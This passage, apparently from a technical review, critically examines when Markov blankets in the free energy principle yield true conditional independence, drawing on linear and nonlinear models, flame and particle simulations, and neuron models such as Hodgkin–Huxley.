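Solenoidal coupling is a bigger problem for the principle because it appears in the first-order term. It arises whenever two states influence each other unequally. Aguilera and his co-authors could remove it between the four kinds of state only by cutting some connections and making the rest symmetric. They point out that organisms depend on asymmetric exchanges of matter and energy with their surroundings, and conclude that the requirements hold only in "a very narrow space of parameters".

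Counting coefficients supports this for exact blankets. A system with one state of each kind has four relaxation rates and eight permitted influences. An exact blanket imposes one equation on these twelve numbers, and the solenoidal condition imposes three. Numbers picked at random from a continuous range would almost never satisfy either condition. The argument is much weaker against approximate blankets, which need no equation to hold exactly. Aguilera and colleagues themselves found no failure at second order in a circular loop, where influence runs from external to sensory to internal to active states and back. The one-way chain is part of such a loop, and its failure is correspondingly slight when g is small.

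### Two systems far from equilibrium

Friston objected that linear equations describe living systems poorly. Aguilera and colleagues then tested two nonlinear systems in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium*. They measured the conditional mutual information, which is the average amount that internal and external states reveal about each other once the blanket is known. It is zero if and only if the blanket is exact. In the one-way chain it is 0.0008 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), compared with 0.017 nats when b is unknown.

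The first system was a pair of coupled Lorenz systems, each with three variables. The two influenced each other only through the blanket, which contained one variable from each. An earlier paper by Friston, Heins and others had reported a blanket in a Gaussian approximation to this pair. Aguilera's team simulated 10 million trajectories from random starting points and estimated the density with a histogram of 25 bins for each variable. The conditional mutual information was clearly positive, so the blanket existed only in the approximation.

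A histogram with six axes and 25 bins on each has about 244 million cells, many more than the number of trajectories. Data this sparse can make independent variables look dependent. The team ran an uncoupled pair as a control, and its value stayed near zero, so sparse data is unlikely to explain the dependence.

The second system, an Ising model, avoids the problem. It was a network of units that are each +1 or −1, with one unit updated at a time. Its six units have only 64 possible states, so the team could calculate the steady state exactly. They examined 10,000 random sets of couplings, all with the pattern of missing links that the free energy principle assumes. The conditional mutual information was zero when the couplings were symmetric and the system was in equilibrium. With asymmetric couplings it was positive, and it grew with the system's distance from equilibrium, especially near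 the transition between ordered and disordered behaviour.

These two studies show that a blanket doesn't follow from the coupling pattern in nonlinear systems either. But both systems have six variables, and a cell has vastly more. Friston's collaborators have put most of their hope in that difference.

### Large systems with few connections

Heins and Da Costa worked out exactly when a missing coupling produces conditional independence in a system with a Gaussian steady state. If internal states don't influence external ones, then for a linear system the blanket is exact if and only if

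Σᵢ Q(η, i) H(i, μ) = 0,

where i runs over every state except η. Each term multiplies the circulation between η and some state i by the precision entry that links i to μ. In the one-way chain there are two terms, 24/109 for the blanket state and −20/109 for the internal state itself. They nearly cancel, which is why the chain comes so close to having a blanket.

Nonlinear systems have extra terms, because Q can change with the system's state. Heins and Da Costa show that if the circulation between two states depends on a third, these terms can keep coupling and conditional dependence from matching. They expect this to be less of a problem for cells or neurons that interact only with their neighbours, but leave it to others to check in realistic models.

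Friston and his co-authors had proposed the more general sparse coupling conjecture, which holds that if either of two states does not influence the other, the two are conditionally independent given all the others. This fails in the one-way chain, where b does not influence η but their precision entry is nonzero (−46/109). Heins and Da Costa therefore state the conjecture for a "generic class of systems", and confirm it for linear systems that meet the solenoidal condition and already have a blanket.

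They then argue that exact blankets should be common in large systems. If interactions are local, most entries of Q and H are zero. Two long lists that are mostly zeros seldom have non-zero entries in the same place, so the sum above should usually be zero. For example, if each list has five non-zero entries in random positions, the chance that none of them coincide is 77% in a system of 100 states and 99.75% in a system of 10,000.

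This argument is weaker than it looks. It assumes that H is sparse, meaning that most pairs of states are already conditionally independent, which is close to the conclusion. A blanket also needs every internal–external pair to be conditionally independent, and as the system grows, the number of pairs rises faster than the failure rate falls. If a tenth of the states are internal and four fifths are external, the expected number of failing pairs in this example rises from about 180 to about 20,000. The non-zero entries of a local system are also not randomly placed. States near the border share neighbours with states on the other side, so overlaps will be most common where the blanket has to separate internal from external states.

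The mathematician Dalton Sakthivadivel proved a result of this kind. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues, 2023) cites it as showing that the conjecture holds for sparsely coupled systems with a probability that tends to one as the system grows. According to *One person's modus ponens* (2022), the result covers both linear and nonlinear systems, but it weakens the blanket to a "soft" one that does not completely seal the inside from the outside. A "blanket index" measures how far a system is from perfect separation, and is zero for a strict blanket.

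*One person's modus ponens* uses the result against Raja and colleagues, who had argued that the free energy principle requires blankets, that some interesting systems lack them, and that the principle therefore can't describe those systems. It replies that large systems do have blankets. But Raja and colleagues were arguing about strict blankets, and the reply concerns soft ones. To complete the reply, someone would have to show that the principle's claims about inference still hold when the blanket leaks, and to what extent.

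### A test on self-replicating spots

The physicist John Pearson ran a more direct test in 2026. *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* describes a simulation in which two chemicals react and diffuse on a 1,024 by 1,024 grid, forming round spots that grow, divide, compete for one of the chemicals and die. The spots are lifelike for a system with only two equations, and every interaction is local.

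Pearson represented each spot's interior by the average concentration in its core and its exterior by the average in a ring just outside its edge. He used the flux, the net rate at which each chemical diffuses across the edge, as the blanket. Across 96,315 observations, conditioning on the flux weakened the linear correlation between inside and outside only from −0.24 to −0.19. The mutual information, which also captures nonlinear dependence, rose from 0.075 to 0.130 nats.

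Pearson explains the rise by the same reasoning that applies to the garden sprinkler. The flux depends on the difference between the concentrations on the two sides, as wet grass depends on rain and the sprinkler. Once the flux is known, a high concentration on one side is evidence of a high concentration on the other. He also conditioned on the concentrations at the edge itself, which are not a common effect of this kind, and this reduced the dependence by only 19%.

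A thick boundary did much better. Pearson took a band of the surrounding chemicals, starting at the spot's edge, and measured the dependence between the interior and a ring beyond the band. He repeated this with discs of the same size where there was no spot.

| Remaining dependence (nats) | No band, flux alone | Band 8 grid points wide | Band 16 wide | Band 24 wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spots | 0.173 | 0.092 | 0.032 | 0.000 |
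| Empty discs | 0.217 | 0.018 | −0.008 | −0.006 |

The small negative values are estimation errors. A spot's radius is about 21 grid points, and a band about that thick is enough to form an approximate blanket. This supports the claim that short-range interactions produce approximate blankets. It also undercuts the use of blankets to identify things, since an arbitrary disc of the chemical mixture containing no spot also has a blanket, which is thinner than the spot's.

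Pearson lists limits of the test. A finer description of the edge might separate the two sides better than two flux values do. The simulation has no noise, although Friston's theory assumes noise, and the test considers only one moment at a time. Beck and Ramstead accept that dynamics with the right couplings do not generally give a steady state with a blanket, and they define blankets over paths instead.

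### Blankets that vary from place to place

If most blankets are approximate, it makes sense to ask how good a blanket is instead of whether it exists. The philosopher Luca Possati bases a theory on this question in *Markov Blanket Density and Free Energy Minimization* (2025). He assigns every point in space a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close the internal and external states there are to being independent, given a local blanket. The number depends on the observer and the scale of observation. In his theory, agents tend to move toward regions where the number is low, which he describes as regions of stronger coupling.

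A graded measure is an improvement, as Pearson's band shows: the spots have a dependence that fades over about one radius, with no sharp line at which screening begins. Possati's version also reintroduces location, so it suits animals moving through an environment but can't apply to variables that have no location.

Possati's interpretation of the scale is harder to accept. He holds that where the density equals 1, no inference is possible and the free energy principle does not apply. But in the three-variable Gaussian example, μ and η are exactly independent given b, which should put the density at 1, and the internal state still carries information about the external one because both depend on b. A perfect blanket prevents information from bypassing it but still lets information pass through.

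### What a membrane guarantees

A causal boundary is not always a statistical one, and Biehl's second system shows that a statistical boundary need not be a causal one either. *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* concludes that a system that interacts with its environment only through a physical border will in general not have the conditional independence of a Markov blanket.

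The one-way chain can represent a simple cell. Let η be the concentration of a hormone outside, b the activity of the receptors in the membrane, and μ the concentration of a messenger molecule inside, each measured relative to its average. The membrane is a complete physical border to the hormone, which can affect the messenger only through the receptors. But the messenger builds up and breaks down over time, so its concentration depends on the receptors' past activity as well as their current activity. The hormone concentration outside is evidence about that past activity.

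How much this matters depends on the cell's chemistry. If the messenger responded to the receptors 100 times faster, the remaining covariance given b would shrink from −0.042 to −0.0016, and the membrane's state would be a good approximation to a blanket. A slow messenger, a strong signal, or feedback from the inside to the receptors could make the approximation poor. These factors don't affect where the membrane is or what it lets through, so a biologist can't tell from the membrane alone how good a blanket it is. Models that treat a neuron's voltages as its blanket have the same problem, because they also start from which variables influence which.

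## Blankets over time: histories and changing parts

The messenger inside the cell depends on what the receptors did earlier, so a single reading of the receptors doesn't fully separate the messenger from the hormone outside. Using the receptors' whole record instead solves this problem for this cell, but in some other systems it makes the separation worse.

### Conditioning on the present or on the past

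Nathaniel Virgo, Fernando Rosas and Martin Biehl named the two options in a commentary on the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues. A time-synchronous blanket separates internal from external states given the blanket's values at the same moment, while a time-unrolled blanket separates them given its values now and at every earlier moment. "Unrolled" refers to drawing the system with a separate copy of each variable for each time step and arrows that run only forward in time. This turns the loop between an organism and its environment into an acyclic graph, so Pearl's rule applies again.

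Virgo and his co-authors prefer the second kind because the first puts too tight a limit on memory. If a time-synchronous blanket exists, internal and external states can share no more information than the blanket contains at that moment. But suppose someone memorises a phone number from a piece of paper, then shuts the paper in a box. Her brain and the paper now hold the same number, and nothing she currently sees or does has to contain it.

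In *Memory and Markov Blankets* (2021), Parr, Da Costa and colleagues had already tried to answer this worry. A steady-state density describes a system whose distribution no longer depends on how it started. An observation amounts to a new start, and until its effect fades, internal and external states can depend on each other even given the current blanket state. They simulated three Gaussian variables whose steady state has an exact blanket, starting every run from the same known values. The internal–external entry of the precision matrix moved away from zero and later returned. They suggest the length of that interval as one measure of how long a memory lasts.

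The mathematics is right, but it doesn't apply to the phone number. In the simulation, the dependence exists only for someone who knows how the run began, and it disappears when averaged over all possible starts. But a stranger who arrived on a random day, knowing nothing about the friend, could still learn what the woman has memorised by opening the box. If people regularly memorise numbers and put the paper away, the dependence is part of the steady state, and a time-synchronous blanket rules it out.

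### How the probability of a path factorises

To see when a history does separate two variables, divide time into very short steps. If the noises are independent, then given the current values of all the variables, each variable's next value is independent of the others' next values. The probability of a whole path is therefore the probability of its starting point multiplied by one factor per variable for every step. In the one-way chain, where η drives b and b drives μ, each step contributes

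p(η′ | η) p(b′ | η, b) p(μ′ | b, μ),

where the prime marks the next value. Once the whole path of b is fixed, every factor contains η or μ but never both. The product over all the steps splits into a part for η and a part for μ, so the two paths are conditionally independent given the path of b.

This requires assuming either that η and μ are independent given b at the first moment, or that the system has been running for so long that its starting point no longer matters. A one-way chain that starts in its own steady state meets neither condition at first, because conditioning on the present value of b leaves a small covariance between η and μ. A record of b that covers one unit of time (the time in which an undisturbed η decays to 37% of its value) shrinks this covariance by 91%, and a record twice as long shrinks it by more than 99%.

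In the symmetric system, each variable decays at rate 2 and neighbours push each other at rate 1. Each step then contributes

p(η′ | η, b) p(b′ | η, b, μ) p(μ′ | b, μ).

The middle factor contains both η and μ, and fixing the path of b doesn't split it. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things*, measure the improbability of a path by its action, which adds up the squared noise needed to produce it. The contribution from b is the integral over time of

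¼(db/dt + 2b − η − μ)².

Expanding the square gives a term ημ/2, which links the two outer variables at every moment. As with the wet grass, the link arises because if b rose while η was low, then μ was probably high.

The two systems therefore fail in opposite ways. The table gives the covariance of η and μ that remains at one moment, depending on what someone knows about b, after both systems have run for a long time.

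| Known about b | One-way chain | Symmetric system |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| Present value | −0.042 | 0 |
| Last one unit of time | −0.004 | −0.025 |
| Whole past | 0 | −0.025 |
| Whole past and future | 0 | −0.046 |

In the symmetric system, b responds only to the sum η + μ, so its history is evidence about the sum but not the difference. The more precisely the sum is known, the more a high η implies a low μ. Given only the present value of b, η and μ are independent because two effects cancel. Earlier values of b pushed η and μ in the same direction, which makes them positively related, but both also influence b, so knowing b makes them negatively related. Conditioning on the whole history of b removes the first effect, which leaves η and μ negatively related.

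Adding variables to a Markov blanket is guaranteed to give another blanket only if the original already separates those variables from the internal states. The present value of b doesn't separate μ from b's own past, so adding that past can break the blanket.

Fasen-Hartmann and Schenk (2024), in *Partial correlation graphs for continuous-parameter time series*, give a test for such cases in linear systems that requires no integration. It applies when the noises are Gaussian, independent and equally strong, and the two variables don't influence each other directly. The test is to multiply the strengths of the two variables' influences on each remaining variable, then add up the products. The two variables' paths are independent given all the other paths if and only if the total is zero. The total is 1 × 0 = 0 for the one-way chain and 1 × 1 = 1 for the symmetric system. Aguilera and colleagues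 found almost the opposite for present values in weakly coupled systems, where independence fails when a blanket state influences both sides.

### Why the blanket needs two parts

The middle variable of the symmetric system is neither sensory nor active, because both sides influence it. When every blanket state is either sensory or active, no factor contains both internal and external states, so the probability of the path splits and the history is an exact blanket. The division into sensory and active states produces this separation, so it is more than a label added afterwards.

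Papers on the path version sometimes omit this condition. In *Metacognitive particles, mental action and the sense of agency*, Sandved-Smith and Da Costa (2024) first write equations in which a single set of blanket states responds to both sides, and they describe this form as one that guarantees a blanket. The symmetric system has that form and is a counterexample. Their next equations, which divide the blanket into sensory and active paths, do guarantee a blanket. Beck and Ramstead make the same mistake. They correctly reason that an observed boundary path acts as a known driving force on two independent subsystems, but they overlook that the path is also evidence about what drove it.

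Friston and colleagues state the condition correctly in words, as no state's rate of change depending on both internal and external states. But their equation requires only that a mixed derivative be zero, and the sum η + μ meets that requirement even though it depends on both.

In a row of noisy cells that each influence only their neighbours, two adjacent cells can form a history blanket, however far the system is from equilibrium. One responds to the left side and to its partner, the other to the right side and to its partner. A single cell isn't enough, because the cells on both sides drive it. This result preserves much of the original idea that blankets are almost inevitable where forces have a short range. But as with the chain of ten variables, it doesn't single out any one thing, since any two adjacent cells in the row will do.

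A whole history is also awkward to use as a boundary. To simplify it, Friston and colleagues assume the noise is smooth and replace the path with its value, velocity, acceleration and higher derivatives at one moment. A Taylor series can then rebuild the path near that moment. For nonlinear systems, their equations for these derivatives are accurate only over short times, so the rebuilt path may not extend back to when someone memorised a phone number last year.

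### Causal blankets

Rosas, Mediano and colleagues (2020), in *Causal blankets*, build the blanket from histories. They start with any system divided into two parts, such as an agent and its environment. The sensory variable is the smallest summary of the environment's past that, together with the agent's past, predicts the agent's next step as well as the full record would. The active variable is the corresponding summary of the agent's past, used to predict the environment. The method doesn't assume a steady state or that the present contains everything relevant about the past.

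They prove that every such division has a causal blanket. The two parts' trajectories are independent given the blanket's trajectory only if the parts' next values are independent given the past. This is again the assumption of independent noises.

We can apply the definition to each of the three-variable systems by taking μ as the agent. In the one-way chain, b is the only environmental variable needed to predict μ, so b is the sensory variable and there is no active one. In the symmetric system, μ also influences b directly, so predicting the environment requires μ itself. The active variable is then the whole agent, with no part of it left behind the blanket. This seems more informative than calling b a boundary or denying that one exists. But because every division has a causal blanket, someone still has to decide which part of the world to call the agent.

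### Things that change their parts

Both kinds of blanket give each variable a fixed label, which is a problem for a cell. If the variables are the positions of molecules, a molecule labelled "internal" keeps that label even if it leaves the cell. The modeller could instead use the concentration at each point in space. Molecules can then come and go, but a cell that crawls will leave its labelled points behind. Neither choice works for a flame travelling along a fuse, because it uses up its fuel and also moves.

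Critics of the free energy principle have argued that Markov blankets can't describe flames. Beck and Ramstead reply that the problem is the fixed labels, which exclude the flame but allow any connected stretch of the fuse to count as a thing, whether or not it is burning.

Their alternative is to identify a boundary by what happens there. For a flame on a one-dimensional fuse, they define the boundary as the point between burned and unburned material and require its temperature to equal the ignition temperature. The most probable temperatures that satisfy this requirement follow the ordinary heat equation with an added heat source that moves with the point. Each piece of fuse is part of the boundary only while the flame passes through it.

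There are far more ways to draw a boundary that can move this freely than a fixed one, so Beck and Ramstead's preference for the simplest good account matters even more here. Describing a burning fuse also requires the path version of the theory, because many flames go out and so have no steady-state density for a time-synchronous blanket to divide.

### How the algorithm assigns labels

The algorithm uses two kinds of hidden variable. The first is three short lists of numbers that summarise the object, the boundary and the environment, and change from moment to moment. The second is a label for each observed element at each moment, which sets the summary that drives that element. An element moving between the environment and the object, in either direction, has to become part of the boundary first, as a molecule has to cross the membrane to enter a cell.

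Neither the summaries nor the labels are known at the start, so the algorithm estimates them in turn. It uses its current estimate of the labels to estimate the summaries over the whole recording, uses those summaries to revise the labels, and then adjusts the rules for how both change. Each estimate draws on later data as well as earlier data, so the label of a piece of fuse at one moment can depend on what happens to it afterwards. In each test, Beck and Ramstead ran 50 rounds of training from at least ten starting points and kept the run with the highest lower bound on the probability of the data under the model.

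They trained it on 200 simulated flames, with fuel, oxidiser and temperature recorded at 200 places and 800 moments. In the best solution, the reaction zone is the object, with boundaries at its front and back, and the burned and unburned fuse together are the environment. When one flame went out, about 120 time units into the simulation, the object and boundary labels disappeared too. Some runs produced stranger divisions, such as one with the burned part of the fuse as the object, but these scored lower.

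The object's summary followed the release of heat but correlated only weakly with the flame's position. The environment's summary tracked that position much better, since the flame is wherever burned fuse meets unburned fuse, and both belong to the environment.

Newton's cradle most clearly shows the difference between fixed and changing labels. An older method based on the forces between the balls found one object centred on the middle ball, regardless of which balls were swinging. In the new algorithm's most common solution, the object is whichever balls are swinging, so after a collision it consists of entirely different balls.

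### What persists when everything is replaced

The last test used Particle Lenia, a simulation in which particles attract or repel each other depending on distance, and randomly arranged particles gather into something like a cell with a nucleus and a membrane. Beck and Ramstead allowed the algorithm up to eleven objects, and it used five. As eight particles circulated between the nucleus and the membrane, their labels changed from nucleus to a part in between to membrane and back again, while the nucleus and the membrane remained. To that extent, the labels can follow a part of a cell as particles enter and leave it.

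But the algorithm also gave the membrane a new label when it grew rotating arms, and gave the nucleus a new one when it contracted. Most people would say the same membrane had changed shape. Beck and Ramstead define types of object by the statistics of their boundaries, so a large enough change in behaviour produces a different type. This is a reasonable way to say what kind of thing is present at a given moment, but it doesn't settle whether the membrane is the same one as before, which is often what people want to know about organisms, since they grow and age. Conversely, the ball that swings out on the right of the cradle behaves like the one that came in on the left, but few people would call them the same object.

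Beck and Ramstead say their results resolve the dispute about flames empirically. The results do show that a model with moving labels can describe a flame sensibly, but all four tests were simulations.

Beck and Ramstead warn against using the algorithm for prediction. It assumes linear dynamics, so it treats any nonlinearity as extra noise. In the general form of the model, the boundary's summary controls how labels change, but the version they tested omits this connection. Without new data, that version's labels drift towards the same fixed probabilities everywhere and no longer indicate where the flame is.

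The factorisation of paths also causes a problem. The fitted model sets the direct links between object and environment to zero, but it lets both drive the same boundary numbers, as in the symmetric system. As a result, the history of the boundary doesn't in general separate the object from the environment, even inside the model. Splitting the boundary's summary into a sensory part and an active part would fix this, but the separation would still be between summaries rather than between pieces of fuse or balls on strings. In the cradle, for example, the boundary's summary still has a value during the long stretches when no ball is part of the boundary.

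## The neuron: a blanket of voltages rather than a membrane

A neuron has an obvious physical border, its membrane, but Hipólito and colleagues argue that its Markov blanket can consist of voltages instead. They identify the blanket from equations that specify which variables influence which. This doesn't guarantee that the voltages make the remaining variables independent, and in some simple cases they don't.

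### Voltages, channels and conductances

The fluids inside and outside a neuron contain different concentrations of charged atoms, or ions. The voltage across the membrane, called the membrane potential, is about −70 millivolts in a resting neuron. Ion channels are proteins that form pores through the membrane, and many open or close depending on this voltage. Conductance measures how easily current flows through the channels, so it rises as more of them open.

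If the membrane potential rises far enough, sodium channels open, positive ions rush in, and the voltage jumps by about 100 millivolts for roughly a millisecond. This spike travels down the axon, the neuron's output fibre, to synapses, its junctions with other neurons. There it releases a chemical transmitter, which opens channels in the receiving neuron and changes its voltage.

Conductances and voltages therefore change each other. In this simplified account, one neuron's conductance affects another's only through a voltage, and the proposed blanket depends on this.

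### Two connected neurons

Hipólito and her co-authors start with one neuron that sends signals and one that receives them.

| Variable | Label | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving neuron's conductance, μ | Internal | dμ/dt = (1/τ)(A₁σ(s) − 2μ − a/τ) |
| Receiving neuron's voltage, a | Active | da/dt = μ |
| Sending neuron's voltage, s | Sensory | ds/dt = η |
| Sending neuron's conductance, η | External | dη/dt = (1/τ)(A₂σ(a) − 2η − s/τ) |

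Here τ sets how fast the neurons respond, σ is an S-shaped curve that converts a voltage into a firing rate, and A₁ and A₂ are the strengths of the connections in each direction. The labels follow the usual rules because the internal state μ does not appear in the equations for s and η, and the external state η does not appear in the equations for a and μ.

For the sending neuron, the labels swap, but the blanket is the same pair of voltages. So the receiving neuron's blanket includes a variable that belongs to another cell. If the receiving neuron has 5,000 senders, 5,000 of its 5,001 blanket variables belong to other cells.

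The equations are a rough description of a single neuron. They come from dynamic causal modelling, a method for estimating the connections between parts of the brain, where they describe the average activity of whole populations of neurons. They don't produce spikes. The second line also makes μ the slope of the voltage, so μ is negative whenever the voltage falls, whereas a real conductance is never negative. In this respect μ resembles the momentum of a particle whose position is a, a comparison Hipólito and colleagues also make.

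### The Hodgkin–Huxley version

Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's more realistic model, from 1952, describes how currents through the membrane produce a spike. In the version that Hipólito and her co-authors label, an experimenter injects current through an electrode in place of the sending neurons.

| Label | Variable | Rate of change |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Membrane potential, a | da/dt = (1/C)[s − g_K μ_K⁴(a − v_K) − g_Na μ_Na³(a − v_Na) − g_l μ_l(a − v_l)] |
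| Internal | Ion channels, μ_K, μ_Na and μ_l | dμᵢ/dt = α(a)(1 − μᵢ) − β(a)μᵢ |
| Sensory | Injected current, s | ds/dt = f_s(η) |
| External | Experimental equipment, η | dη/dt = f_η(a, s, η) |

The subscripts stand for potassium (K), sodium (Na) and a "leak" through other channels (l). Each μᵢ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how far the gates of one kind of channel are open. Multiplying its power by the constant g gives the conductance of those channels. Current through a channel changes direction at the voltage v, called the reversal potential. Closed gates open at the rate α and open gates close at the rate β, both of which depend on the voltage. C is the membrane's capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to change the voltage. (A preprint of the paper lists the external state simply as "Electrophysiologist".)

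Hodgkin and Huxley's original model treats the leak as constant and has another variable, which describes how the sodium channels shut soon after they open. Restoring both features would not change the labels, because the extra variable responds only to the neuron's own voltage.

The paper's description of this model doesn't quite match the equations. In the text, the current influences the channels, which influence the voltage. In the equations, the current acts on the voltage, and the channels respond to the voltage. The rules allow either route. But Hipólito and her co-authors state that only a neuron's own conductances directly influence its voltage, which holds for their two-neuron model but not for this one.

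Hipólito and her co-authors also label two simpler models. In the Morris–Lecar model the internal state is the opening of potassium channels, and in the FitzHugh–Nagumo model it is a "recovery" variable that doesn't stand for any particular part of the cell. The same neuron's internal state can therefore be the slope of its voltage, three kinds of channel, one kind of channel or an abstract quantity, depending on the model. Researchers choose among these models partly for convenience, and Hipólito and her co-authors note that the Hodgkin–Huxley model is too complicated for most work on networks. Choosing for convenience is harmless if the labels describe a model, but awkward if they are supposed to describe a boundary that the neuron has whichever model is used.

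### Why this blanket is not the cell's surface

Ion channels are in the membrane, so they would be blanket states if the membrane were the blanket, but here they are internal states. Hipólito and her co-authors argue that because dynamics define the blanket, the same formalism applies "even in the absence of clear spatial boundaries".

They are right about the formalism, but the neuron is an odd example because it has a very clear spatial boundary. The example does show that a cell's proposed blanket can differ from its border in space.

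Part of the mismatch also comes from giving the whole cell a single voltage. In a real neuron, the voltage at the tips of the axon can differ from the voltage in the cell body. If a modeller divides each neuron into compartments with their own voltages, the sensory states could be the voltages at the ends of the senders' axons, and the active states the voltages at the ends of the neuron's own axon. Everything else in the neuron, including the voltage of its cell body, could be internal. The blanket would then have a location, at the ends of these axons, though it would still not be the whole membrane.

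In *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2021) similarly treat the synapses through which a neuron receives signals as its sensory states, and its axon and axon terminals as its active states.

| Part of the neuron | Hipólito and colleagues (two-neuron model) | Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming synapses | Fixed connection strengths, so not states at all | Sensory states |
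| Axon and terminals | No separate variable; the curve σ stands in for the output | Active states |
| Membrane potential | Active state | Changes in it count as inference, which suggests an internal state |

Other papers in the same tradition do count the membrane as part of the blanket. *On Markov blankets and hierarchical self-organisation* identifies a cell's blanket with its membrane, and Parr and colleagues include the membrane in the blanket of a bacterium.

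Conditional independence holds between variables, and a synapse has several, including its transmitter concentration, its number of open receptors and its strength, which changes with learning. Someone using an anatomical version of the blanket would have to choose among these before testing for conditional independence. The anatomical versions are easier to picture, and a biologist could point to the blanket under a microscope, but the voltage version has the advantage of coming with equations.

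### Do the voltages separate the conductances?

Hipólito and her co-authors hold that the pattern of influences gives conditional independence "under mild assumptions", but they don't calculate it. The Hodgkin–Huxley model is a clear case in which the independence fails.

Suppose the equipment injects a brief pulse of current every 50 milliseconds, and each pulse triggers one spike. During a spike the voltage passes through zero twice, once rising and once falling, and the current is off both times. Potassium channels open slowly, so more of them are open at the second crossing. Someone who knows only the present voltage and current can't tell the two crossings apart, but she can if she also reads the equipment's timer. The present voltage and current are therefore not a Markov blanket between the channels and the timer, because the timer still gives her information about the channels when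 she knows both.

A record of the voltage solves this, because it shows whether the voltage is rising or falling. The equations also split the blanket into sensory and active states, so the histories of these states separate the two sides exactly if the noises are independent. The voltage and current are therefore a much better candidate for a time-unrolled blanket than for a time-synchronous one.

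The two-neuron model allows an exact calculation once a straight line replaces the curve σ. Set τ to 1 and add independent noise of equal strength to the two conductances:

dμ/dt = ks − 2μ − a + noise

dη/dt = la − 2η − s + noise

The voltages still follow da/dt = μ and ds/dt = η. The number k is the strength of the connection from sender to receiver, and l is the strength of the connection back.

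At steady state, the covariance of μ and η is zero for any k and l that keep the system stable, so the two conductances are independent at any one moment without conditioning on the voltages. If k = l, each conductance is also independent of both voltages, and the blanket is exact. But the empty set would then also be a blanket, as with the momentum of a particle in thermal equilibrium, and μ carries no information about the sender's channels.

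Most chemical synapses work in one direction, so l = 0 is often the more natural case. Then μ is correlated with s, η with a, and the two voltages with each other. Conditioning on both voltages gives the conductances, which were uncorrelated before, a covariance of −k³/(64 + 24k²).

| Strength k, with l = 0 | Correlation of the conductances | Correlation given both voltages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | −0.00003 |
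| 1 | 0 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.26 |

The first row is probably the most realistic for a single synapse. A spike of about 100 millivolts in the sender often changes the receiver's voltage by a millivolt or less, so k would be small and the failure too slight to measure. The equations were built for strongly connected populations, which could be in the lower rows.

Losing an influence preserves the pattern of couplings but not independence. In the calculation, two neurons with k = l = 0.5 have an exact blanket, and removing the connection back to the sender makes it inexact. This qualifies the paper's remark that losing an influence preserves the blanket structure and gaining one usually destroys the independence.

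Conditioning on voltage histories restores the blanket here, but only trivially. Because μ is the slope of a, a record of the receiver's voltage determines its conductance exactly. The blanket separates the two conductances because, given that record, knowing the other conductance adds no information about the receiver's.

Miguel Aguilera and Christopher Buckley object to this kind of analysis in a commentary on the paper by Bruineberg and colleagues. They name Hipólito and her co-authors among those who predicted that blankets would be common in brain networks, and trace the prediction to an assumption that couplings are weak and the system is near equilibrium. Aguilera and Buckley accept that systems with loops and unequal influences can have blankets, but only in "highly specific cases".

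The two-neuron calculation supports their claim about exact blankets, since equal connections in both directions are such a specific case. It also shows how little dependence can remain across an inexact blanket. The six-unit Ising model in *Knitting a Markov blanket is hard when you are out-of-equilibrium* suggests the same, and researchers use larger models of this type for networks of neurons. But each unit in these models represents a whole neuron, so the blanket consists of other neurons rather than voltages.

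### Influences the model leaves out

So far we have assumed that the equations include every coupling. Real neurons also affect one another in ways that bypass the synapse, and these effects could cross the blanket.

| Influence | How it works | What it does to the blanket |
|---|---|---|
| Gap junctions | Channels join the interiors of two cells and carry current between them | Voltage acts on voltage, which the rules allow; ions and small molecules that pass through could link internal to external states |
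| Diffusing transmitters | Transmitter spreads through the fluid and acts on distant cells | The concentration near the receiver has to join the sensory states |
| Electric fields | Current across one membrane changes the voltage just outside its neighbours | The sender's conductance can act directly on the receiver's voltage, which the rules forbid |
| Potassium in the fluid | Active neurons release potassium, which shifts the reversal potential v_K of their neighbours | Both neurons' channels change a variable that affects them both |

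Gap junctions usually don't disrupt the blanket, because they add a term for the sender's voltage to the equation for the receiver's voltage, and both voltages are already in the blanket. They matter mainly if the model also includes chemicals inside the cells, or if it leaves out the voltage of a cell that shares a gap junction with the neuron.

Diffusing transmitters require a larger change to the blanket of voltages. Ramstead and colleagues simulate 256 neurons whose signals fade with distance, and compare this to both synaptic connections and "diffuse neuromodulator release". Neuromodulators are transmitters that adjust the activity of many neurons. Each simulated neuron responds to the combined signal at its own position. A blanket of voltages alone would have no variable for that signal, though a modeller could add one.

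Potassium is harder to deal with. The Hodgkin–Huxley equations treat v_K as a constant, but it depends on the potassium concentration outside the cell. If two neurons share a small pocket of fluid, channels in both neurons change the concentration there. The concentration is therefore neither sensory nor active, like the middle variable of the symmetric system, and even its complete history would not in general separate the two neurons. Electric fields raise the same difficulty if the modeller adds the voltage of the shared fluid to the blanket.

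These influences are usually weaker than synaptic ones, and for many purposes it is sensible to ignore them. The resulting blanket then belongs to the simplified model, and how well it describes the neuron depends on how much the model leaves out.

### Tests on recorded and simulated neurons

Hipólito and her co-authors acknowledge that they worked from known equations, and that in most practical settings researchers have to estimate the interactions from data. Researchers have several methods for doing this with neurons, but they use them to look for a different kind of blanket.

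Chen (2022), in *Bayesian Coherence Analysis for Microcircuit Structure Learning*, treats each neuron's activity as one variable and searches for the smallest set of other neurons that best predicts it, which is a blanket in Pearl's sense. Chen tested the method on 100 simulated neurons in two groups of 50. A stimulus activated the first group, and each neuron in the second received input from two randomly chosen neurons in the first. The analysis covered only the 49 neurons in the second group that fired. Chen counted two neurons as truly linked if they shared an input, which gave 98 links among 1,176 pairs.

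| Method | True links found (of 98) | False links (of 1,078 unlinked pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation, strictest threshold | 98 | 916 |
| Regression | 82 | 111 |
| Chen's method | 63 | 30 |

Correlation links almost all neurons to one another, because neurons that respond to the same stimulus tend to fire together. Testing for conditional independence removes most of these links, but it also misses about a third of the true ones.

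The neurons in the second group are not connected to each other. They appear in each other's blankets only because the analysis leaves out the first group. They would be independent given the first group's past activity. So a neuron's blanket, in this sense, depends on which other neurons the experimenter records.

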